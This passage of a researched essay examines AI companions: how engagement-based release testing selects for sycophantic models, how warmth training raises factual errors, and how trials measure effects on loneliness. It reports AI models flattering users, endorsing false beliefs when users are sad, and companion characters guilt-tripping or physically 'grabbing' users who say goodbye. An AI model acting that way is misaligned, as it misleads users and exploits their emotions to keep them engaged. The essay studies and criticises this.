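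Usage tests then helped decide which version the public got. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that engineers made many versions, chose the few that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

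The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too keen to prolong conversations and praise the user. According to OpenAI's own account, some expert testers also felt the model was slightly off. The company released HH anyway because the people who had tried it seemed to like it. Its launch checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy at the time. It has since added one, and later began testing for emotional reliance as well.

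Many users complained within days. The earlier test hadn't necessarily failed, because it measured whether users came back. Someone who dislikes being called a genius but returns the next morning for help with a spreadsheet still counts in the model's favour.

The withdrawal was also only partial. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was among the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, its chief executive, described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

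In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help reduce compliments that people soon tire of. It may do less to reduce emotional reliance, because a reliant user can stay satisfied for years.

### How usage tests select for flattery

HH had been trained on users' ratings, so the usage test wasn't the only cause of its flattery. But a usage test can favour flattery even when training doesn't.

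Suppose a company trains five versions of its companion, rewarding only quality, and releases the one that brings the most users back the next day. Small accidental differences in data and settings give each version an independent 20 per cent chance of turning out noticeably flattering. If a flattering version always beats a candid one on next-day returns, the company releases a candid model only when all five are candid, which happens 33 per cent of the time. The chance of releasing a flattering model is therefore 67 per cent, and with ten versions it rises to 89 per cent.

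Although the engineers never directly rewarded flattery, the company selected for it by choosing the version with the best engagement numbers, just as Chai's system chose the best of four replies.

In practice the effect would be weaker, since tests are noisy and people also return to a model because it's useful. But companies test repeatedly, and each winning version can become the starting point for the next batch. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes Meta's models for social chat characters, which went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta judged them partly by engagement in live tests, and engagement rose from version to version. The paper reports that the models stayed safe and kept following their instructions. A small bias towards flattery in each test could still add up over that many rounds.

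Some developers now select for engagement before a live test begins. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether a new version will bring users back within six hours, and uses the prediction to decide which versions are worth testing on people. The paper states that its target "is not user welfare" and that someone may return because the assistant helped or because it didn't.

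Usage tests can also let a growth target lead to a flattering model without anyone writing the target into a training reward. A manager only has to set a goal for daily users and choose between versions of the model by their test results. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo that included the goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The pressure there came from competitors, but a local government's target could work in the same way if a company passed it on to its product team.

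A company can limit the risk by ruling out some versions regardless of how well they retain users. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that does this for system prompts. Software proposes up to three new prompts at a time, and only those that pass a clinical review are tested on users. The test lasts about 48 hours and measures how many users return the next day. A prompt that does worse on safety or sycophancy tests can't be selected, however many users return.

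A check like this might well have stopped HH, but it can catch only what its tests measure. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to exploit 2 per cent of users looked normal on sycophancy benchmarks.

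## What traits do models built to be warm and to keep users show?

Models trained to sound warmer make more factual mistakes and agree with more false beliefs, and they do worst when the user is sad. Several popular companion apps also try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. Neither trait is universal, and researchers disagree about how much of the loss in accuracy comes from warmth itself.

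### Training five models to be warmer

In the best-known experiment on warmth, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained five models, ranging in size from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on 1,617 ordinary ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o had first rewritten each reply to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend.

The researchers then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with the largest rise, 8.6 points, on medical questions.

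The researchers also added a sentence or two to the questions, in which the user mentioned a feeling, praised the model or suggested a wrong answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

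In one example, a user says he has been feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and tells him he is right. The paper's summary says errors rose by 10 to 30 points. That range presumably reflects particular models and conditions, since the averages are mostly lower.

Anger and happiness made no clear difference, so sadness seems to matter more than emotion in general. This is a problem for companion apps, whose users often write when they feel low. The man who writes on Friday that he is tired and never knows what to say combines a low mood with a belief that may be false. But his question has no known correct answer, unlike nearly all of the questions in the experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues report only early evidence that warm models also side with users too readily when giving personal advice.

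### Is warmth the cause?

Retraining a model on almost anything can damage it, so the researchers checked whether something other than warmth explained the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

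The most informative check was to train three of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be "cold" (direct, brief and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. If retraining alone had caused the damage, the cold models should have shown it too.

Asking for warmth in the system prompt, without retraining the model, also raised errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent. Prompting is closer than retraining to what a small companion company does when it writes a character for a model it rents.

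Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the experiment needed a neutral comparison model, trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They collected about ten times as many conversations from the same source and trained three small models on the unaltered replies. These neutral models deteriorated about as much as warm ones, and sometimes more. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, Llama's accuracy fell by 9 points whether it was trained on the unaltered replies or the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the mismatch between the long, rambling conversations used in training and the short factual questions in the tests.

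Both results could be right, because small models may lose accuracy from any retraining, while larger ones may lose it when retrained to be warm but not when retrained to be cold. Shi and colleagues' models had only 7 or 8 billion weights, and the only model that lost general knowledge in the *Nature* experiment was the smallest one tested. Neither paper includes a neutral control on the larger models, which would settle much of the question.

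The studies also disagree about the effect of emotion, so the finding about sad users may not hold for every model. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to questions, their models became more honest under pressure in all six comparisons, by 5 to 24 points, although medical reasoning got worse in five of the six.

Another problem with treating the *Nature* result as a finding about tone is that the rewriting instructions, which Ibrahim and colleagues printed in an earlier version of the paper, asked for reassurance and for "acknowledging and validating their feelings". The models therefore learned validation along with friendliness. It is worrying that they extended the validation from feelings to facts, but training them on examples that were warm without constantly validating might have had a different effect.

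### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied a trait that has more to do with keeping users than with agreeing with them. In 200 runs on each of six companion apps, they had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye. They checked the character's reply to each goodbye for guilt-tripping, hooks or pressure.

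| App | Goodbyes met with manipulation | Carried advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The first five apps averaged 37.4 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other characters said they would suffer if left alone, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In about one in eight manipulative replies, the character refused to let the user go, for instance by grabbing the user's arm.

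Flourish, a wellness app, showed none of this behavior. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. A companion app can evidently let users say goodbye without trying to keep them, at least if its maker has little to gain from longer conversations.

The differences among the other apps don't follow their business models neatly. Talkie, which earns most of its money from advertising, pressed users to stay far more often than Replika, which relies on subscriptions. But Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it also carried advertisements and had publicly described training its chatbot to prolong conversations. Either Chai had changed its methods by 2025, or a model can learn to hold people's attention without pressing them to stay when they say goodbye.

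Some of the manipulation may come from the characters rather than the underlying model. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users write many of these. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will object when someone leaves. But the companies still choose which characters to promote, and the effect on the person leaving could be the same either way.

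To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a plain farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion said it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. The paper's headline claim of an increase of up to 14 times roughly fits the message counts, but time rose about sixfold.

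Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra replies people sent after the other messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In 250 of the continued conversations that the researchers read, three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many kept replying out of politeness.

In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app, and that needy and coercive messages had the strongest effect. A company might therefore keep a tactic if it tracks session length but drop it if it tracks retention. The curiosity hook is the most worrying tactic because it held people longest and provoked little anger.

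### Companionship and boundaries in general assistants

General assistants also encourage attachment, even when nobody has asked them to act as companions. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a test of this, *INTIMA*, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They listed 31 user behaviours, such as naming the AI or preferring it to people, drawn mostly from 53 Reddit posts about companionship with ChatGPT. Language models then wrote 368 messages showing those behaviours.

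The researchers sent the messages to four models and used a fifth to label the replies. Some labels mark companionship-reinforcing behaviour, which covers agreeing excessively, claiming to have human feelings, trying to keep the conversation going, and suggesting that the AI is better than people. Others mark boundary-keeping, such as pointing the user to other people, admitting its limits as a program, or declining to play a human role. One reply can contain both kinds of behaviour.

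All four models reinforced companionship more than they kept boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in between. The least common reinforcing behaviour was suggesting that the AI was better than people.

In one message, a user thanked the AI for being the only one who truly understood him. Claude thanked him warmly and encouraged him to look after his human relationships as well. Gemma said how much the message meant to it, asked what else was on his mind and said it was there for him, but didn't mention other people.

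Claude was the most likely to mention human connections when users talked about love or friendship with the AI, but it set as few boundaries as Gemma when they described grief, loneliness or mental illness. o3-mini did better on those messages. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable, which fits the *Nature* finding about sadness.

The scores count a follow-up question as an attempt to retain the user, although good listeners also ask questions. The original test used one reply per message and one judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied the same labels with three judges. All three gave different answers in only about 1.6 per cent of cases, so the labels seem usable. The researchers tested the four models in 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

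### How often models take the user's side

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Overall, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and the forum decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of plainly harmful actions, such as forging a signature.

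If a model disagrees with a forum's verdicts half the time, and always in the user's favour, independent judgment probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. The forum's verdicts can still be wrong, and they reflect the manners of its mostly American users.

An average also doesn't show how much models differ. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a related test of eight models, found that the share of such posters whom a model failed to fault ranged from 18 to 65 per cent. It also found emotional validation in 76 per cent of replies to people seeking advice. By Li and colleagues' rule, reassurance alone isn't sycophancy, so the 76 per cent figure doesn't measure how often models mislead people.

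These models are mostly from the time of GPT-4o. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including some from the newest generation, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers sent each model 60 opening messages about economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give a stranger. In each message the user leaned toward one choice, and the researchers counted the arguments for and against it in the reply.

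Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, and letting a model reason for longer before answering made little difference. But models released since 2024 showed no trend towards more sycophancy. If competition for users were steadily making general assistants more flattering, sycophancy should have risen over those two years.

Conlon and Schwardmann also had people use a chatbot instructed to be especially sycophantic. They rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the flattering model, but those experiments compared flattery with candour, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of flattery with a larger amount. People may like some flattery and tire of more. If so, a company seeking high ratings would increase flattery only to roughly the level its users enjoy.

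That level could be much higher in a companion app. Someone writing to a companion about a quarrel may mainly want to hear that he was right, while someone deciding how to invest wants to know whether the plan is sound and may have money at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann's test involved no emotional conversation or companion characters, so it provides little evidence about either.

A model's published sycophancy rate may not match what its users see. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares replies from ordinary chat products with those from programming interfaces, where most benchmarks run. A companion app adds its own system prompt and stored memories, which could also change the rate.

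### Finding a trait inside a model

Researchers can also look for a trait in a model's internal activity. One method, which Anthropic's researchers helped develop, uses persona vectors. As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A persona vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the steps. Starting from a plain description of a trait such as sycophancy, software prompts the model to show the trait in some replies and its opposite in others. It then averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other:

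v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The result, v, is the persona vector. To strengthen the trait without retraining, a developer can add a multiple of v to the activations while the model is writing. Subtracting it weakens the trait. The developer can also measure how far the activations lie along v to detect when a model is drifting towards flattery.

Training for warmth could also increase flattery if the model's directions for the two traits are less than 90 degrees apart. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each direction has a length of one and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. Training that moves the model two units along the warmth direction then also moves it 0.6 units along the flattery direction. If the two directions were at right angles, the cosine would be zero and the model could become warmer without becoming more flattering.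 Real training changes a model in more complicated ways, but this example shows how the effect could differ between models if the angle differs.

Traits can also spread between models through training data that contains no obvious examples of them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained on a second model's replies can pick up its tendency to agree, even when the replies concern neutral subjects. A company that makes AI companions could pass on flattery this way by training a smaller model on a larger one's output, and reading the training data might not reveal it.

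### Must a warm companion flatter?

In principle, a model can be warm without encouraging emotional reliance. Claude's reply to the grateful user, for example, was warm and still pointed him to other people. It is harder to know whether a developer can train a model to behave that way reliably.

Shi and colleagues wrote a second training set of 4,803 examples, matched more closely to their tests. In one version every reply was warm, while in the other the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when the user was seeking agreement, and warm for emotional support.

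| Model and training | Honest under pressure | Resisted agreeing with the user | Empathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 50% | 3.7% | 3.47 |
| Llama, always warm | 27% | 3.7% | 3.61 |
| Llama, tone fitted to task | 42% | 9.6% | 3.57 |
| Qwen3, original | 31% | 6.4% | 3.95 |
| Qwen3, always warm | 22% | 6.4% | 3.56 |
| Qwen3, tone fitted to task | 51% | 7.9% | 3.69 |
| DeepSeek, original | 68% | 4.3% | 3.55 |
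| DeepSeek, always warm | 55% | 5.6% | 3.64 |
| DeepSeek, tone fitted to task | 62% | 5.6% | 3.58 |

These results include some of the better evidence for a trade-off between warmth and honesty, although the paper's title defends empathy. All three models trained to be constantly warm scored 9 to 23 points lower on honesty than the originals. The experiment had no version retrained in a neutral tone, so retraining itself may have caused some of the drop. But the always-warm models were also less honest than the models trained on the same questions to adjust their tone. In a separate trial, a single run on one small model, the researchers rewarded empathy, and the model became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

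There is also some evidence that the traits can improve together. With fitted tone, Llama gained slightly in empathy, and its resistance to agreeing with users rose from 3.7 to 9.6 per cent. It still gave in about nine times out of ten, and its honesty fell. No model in the table improved on all three measures.

Instructions alone didn't work much better. Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts, including one that warned against sycophancy. Even with the best of them, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the user 89 per cent of the time and Llama 77 per cent. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm about feelings and direct about facts did preserve most of its accuracy in mathematics.

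A drawback of the fitted-tone approach for companions is that the model learns warmth and firmness largely separately, comforting people in one kind of conversation and correcting them in another. A reply to the man's message on Friday needs both, because he is unhappy and is also asking for permission to do something he may regret. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real messages often mix these needs and that their method assigned one tone to each dataset.

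Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They consider it an open question whether either method would preserve both traits. On present evidence, flattery looks like a common but not inevitable side effect of training for warmth, so developers who don't work against it should expect some.

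### What a candid companion would need

To disagree kindly, a companion has to treat a user's feelings and conclusions differently. It can acknowledge that the man is tired and dreads the small talk without agreeing that he should cancel. Training examples would have to show the companion acknowledging the feeling and disputing the conclusion in the same reply. Many would also need to involve sad and lonely users, since INTIMA and the *Nature* experiment both suggest that models are less candid with them.

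Letting a user leave is the easiest of these traits to build. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the plain farewell wished people a calm and peaceful day, and most left within seconds. It is much harder to build a companion that ends the conversation itself, for instance by telling the man at half past six to get his coat. A reward for continued conversation would teach the model not to do this. Rewarding short conversations wouldn't work either, because some people need to talk for an hour, and Meta's experience with "Love" reactions shows that a model can learn to say goodbye for no reason. Training would need some evidence of what happened afterwards, such as the man's account of the dinner the next day.

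Encouraging a user to see his friends also depends on memory. A companion can't remind him that he said he missed a friend last week unless it stored the remark and treats it as a reason for him to go out. MiniMax sells better memory to Talkie's subscribers as a way to bond with a character. The same stored facts could serve either purpose, depending on the system prompt and training.

A model also has to stay candid when the user doesn't want candor. In the earlier worked example, a model trained only for quality flattered the man 8 per cent of the time. If he dislikes its candid reply and regenerates it five times, and each attempt is independent, he has a 34 per cent chance of getting at least one reply that says he can stay home. With a model that flatters 40 per cent of the time, the chance is 92 per cent.

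## What happens to the people who use them?

A conversation with an AI companion usually makes people feel less lonely for a while. Trials lasting two to four weeks have found little lasting change in the average user's wellbeing. The clearest harm comes from flattering advice. People rate it more highly than candid advice, but it makes them less willing to make up after a quarrel.

The strongest evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers assign people to groups by chance. The groups should then be alike on average, so if one group ends up lonelier, the cause is probably the treatment it received.

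### A month of talking to ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chat mode and topic. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice, or spoke to an "engaging" voice that was more emotionally expressive. Each day they discussed a set personal topic, a set impersonal topic, or whatever they liked.

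The assigned conditions made little difference. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed. The largest gap was about 0.1 points on the five-point scale for dependence. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who chose their own.

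Participants chose how long to talk and averaged 5.3 minutes a day, though one averaged nearly 28. Those who talked for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent and seeing less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start.

But nobody assigned them those extra minutes. A woman whose partner moves out in the second week might talk to the chatbot more and also become lonelier, and the data would look the same as if the chatbot had made her lonely.

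People assigned the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people assigned to type. The voice therefore increased use, but dependence was lower than with typing for the same amount of use, so the voice could have raised or lowered dependence overall. The advantage of the voices also faded among the people who used them most.

Across all conditions, people became very slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues did not include a group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

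Most participants had never used a companion app, and their dependence was low, averaging 1.45 after the first week on a scale that starts at 1, so the trial is weak evidence about people who already rely on a companion. It suggests that limiting a chatbot to impersonal topics wouldn't prevent dependence, because the link between long use and dependence was stronger with impersonal topics than when participants could choose their own.

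### Models that seek a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later pair of trials that varied the model's character directly. The researchers used a method much like persona vectors to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to intensely sociable. The sociable versions joked, claimed to have feelings, shared details about themselves and showed an interest in the user.

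In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. The researchers also assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

| Outcome, on a 100-point scale | Sociable versions compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points higher | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
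| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Stable |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points higher | Fell, faster with sociable versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose, faster with sociable versions |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Compared once, at the end |

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can stop enjoying cigarettes and still crave them. Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this with the sociable models, which people enjoyed less over time but minded losing more. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may be the sadness people ordinarily feel when something ends.

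After a month, people who used sociable models were no better or worse off in depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection than people who used cold ones. The sociable models slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect faded.

People who had discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics. The gap was 0.06 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with how much people ordinarily differ. Compared with the single-conversation group, the political conversations seem to have helped a little and the personal ones seem to have had no effect. But the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so this explanation is tentative.

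The paper also sorts participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell, and finds that 23 per cent wanted it more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would have landed in this group if both measures had moved up or down at random. The difference between versions of the model is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a sociable model rather than a cold one, and for every 11 who also discussed personal matters, as users of companion apps do.

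Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made surprisingly little difference to users' attachment. A month of short conversations may be too little for stored memories to have much effect.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of sociability, and the most sociable version put people off. Typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that peak. A company that tuned a companion for engagement would therefore probably choose a pleasant character over an extremely clingy one, and the pleasant character also produced the most attachment in this trial.

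### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how flattering advice affects people in a dispute. In two of them, people imagined being the poster in a Reddit dispute where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel of their own with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's conduct as either justified or unjustified.

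A single flattering reply or conversation changed people's views. Those who got the flattering version felt more in the right than those who got the critical one, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined disputes and by 25 per cent in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour, by 28 and 21 per cent in the imagined disputes and by 10 per cent in the real ones. In letters to the other person, half of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

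Yet people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again.

This result is the most important one for the growth question because a company that compared these two models on users' ratings or intention to return would release the flattering one. If it succeeded, its sales and usage figures would rise, but they wouldn't reflect the friendships its users hadn't repaired.

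In the imagined disputes, a cooler, more machine-like tone didn't change how flattering replies affected people's judgment. Telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't change the effect either, although they trusted it less than the same reply attributed to a human. Reminding users of companion apps that they are talking to a virtual character may therefore do little to protect them from its flattery.

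The experiments have two main weaknesses. The comparison model criticised the user, so some of the gap may come from that criticism rather than from the other model's flattery. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some people may have been right not to apologise, but in the imagined disputes the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* addresses the first weakness by adding a neutral model. For three weeks, people discussed personal dilemmas four times a week with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while another group used no chatbot. By the end, the flattered group was less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the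 chatbot as by the people they knew.

The man with the dinner invitation might therefore still see his friend but enjoy the dinner slightly less, because the friend interrupts him and sometimes disagrees. An effect this small would be hard to notice in one person, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it grows.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose one to continue with. Just under 55 per cent picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. The rest chose a neutral or challenging chatbot, so there is also substantial demand for candour, though less than for flattery.

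### How much loneliness a companion relieves

The best evidence of benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the researchers who studied how apps respond to a goodbye. In one experiment, people rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after spending 15 minutes in one of several ways.

| How people spent 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
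|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI companion helped about as much as a person did, although that person was a stranger. The change after watching YouTube was too small to be sure of. The groups in the table had only 37 to 58 people each, after the researchers excluded about half the participants, mostly for misreading a question about the survey. The results held when the researchers included those people.

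In a second, week-long experiment, people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day felt less lonely after every session, by about 6 points on average. After talking, they were also less lonely than a group who only filled in the daily survey, and the difference was clear on four of the seven days. But loneliness fell over the week in both groups, and at least as fast among people who had no companion, so there is no sign that the daily relief accumulated.

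De Freitas and colleagues then compared three chatbots built on the same model. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and an unemotional assistant by 2.1. The third chatbot, which could only help with things like grammar and arithmetic, did not reduce it. Most of the difference seemed to come from feeling heard, which people rated at 71 out of 100 for the companion and 25 for the assistant.

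This makes it harder to reduce flattery in companions, because people also chose the flattering chatbot for making them feel understood. A developer who removed flattery carelessly might remove some of the comfort too.

The week-long experiment also gave some support to the idea that engagement is a sign of benefit, since people who sent more messages felt more relief. But they chose how many to send, so perhaps people who were getting more out of the conversation kept talking.

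A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) was less encouraging. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-term students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, talked to a supportive AI friend, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by about 9 per cent.

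The trial's design somewhat favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the student pairs had met briefly in person and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also become a friend or introduce someone to other people, but that is a real advantage of people rather than a flaw in the trial.

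The two sets of results are compatible, because De Freitas and colleagues mostly measured loneliness minutes after a conversation, while the Canadian researchers looked for a change over two weeks. A companion may relieve loneliness after each conversation without making people less lonely two weeks later.

On present evidence, the people most likely to benefit are those who feel lonely at a particular moment and have nobody to talk to. The participants in these trials were mostly ordinary adults and students. People with severe or chronic loneliness might gain more or become reliant more easily. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas notes that loneliness is especially common among older people and young men, and that chatbots for these groups would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation. Older people who live with companion robots could also respond differently from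 adults who use an app.

### What happened when people stopped

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking the websites.

The people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still less lonely. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't clearly change, and they worked about as much as before.

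Most of these users turned to ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3 per cent of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The result suggests that AI can replace human contact without offering companionship, by answering questions people used to ask one another.

The study has some weaknesses. About a quarter of the one-day group dropped out, against 14 per cent of the two-week group. Participants also knew they had given up AI, so they may have expected to feel better or made a special effort to see people. A similar trial with committed companion users would still be very informative, because none of the trials described here asked such people to stop. The effect on them could be much larger, or it could be the opposite if losing the companion left them with nobody.

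### Why surveys can't show which came first

Surveys often find that heavy users of AI companions are lonelier than other people. This could mean that companions make people lonely, that lonely people seek out companions, or that something else, such as a divorce, causes both.

An AI companion could help everyone who uses it and still look harmful in a survey. Suppose lonely people score 70 out of 100 on a loneliness scale without a companion and 60 with one, while people with plenty of friends score 30 and don't use one. If all the lonely people use a companion, a survey would show users at 60 and non-users at 30. Users would look twice as lonely as non-users, even though the companion had lowered their scores by 10 points.

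In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, which let them see whether changes in chatbot use came before or after changes in loneliness. When people used social chatbots more, they later reported feeling more emotionally isolated. They also used chatbots more after feeling less socially connected.

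Each result depended on the measure. The first came from a single question about isolation, and chatbot use didn't clearly predict a decline on the broader measure of social connection. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other, but Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and advise caution.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. Of the 1,182 users who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections rely on assumptions about why people left. Some may have made new friends and lost interest in the survey, while others may have become too depressed to answer.

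The order of events doesn't prove cause either. Someone whose friends are drifting away might start using an AI companion in March and report being lonely in June. The fading friendships would have caused both the companion use and the loneliness, even though the companion use came first.

The same problem makes it hard to say which users are most at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions. Companions may harm these people most, or they may already have been struggling the most before they began using them.

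### When willingness to pay overstates the benefit

What people spend on a product can overstate its benefit if they want it more than they think is good for them.

Suppose the man pays 0.1 yuan a minute for his companion app. On Sunday he decides to use it for an hour each evening. When evening comes, he is tired and the character is charming, so he stays for three hours and spends 18 yuan rather than 6. An economist who looks only at his spending would conclude that the extra two hours were worth at least 12 yuan to him, but he would have preferred not to buy them.

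His Sunday plan isn't necessarily wiser. He may have forgotten how bad a lonely evening feels, and three hours of company might have been what he needed. But if he makes the same plan every Sunday, breaks it every evening and regrets it every morning, his spending is a poor guide to what is good for him.

Reliance also distorts GDP-B, which uses the payment people would want for giving up a product. That payment depends on what his life would be like without the app now, but the benefit of the app depends on what his life would have been like if he had never started:

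payment he would want = life with the app − life without it now

benefit of the app = life with the app − life if he had never started

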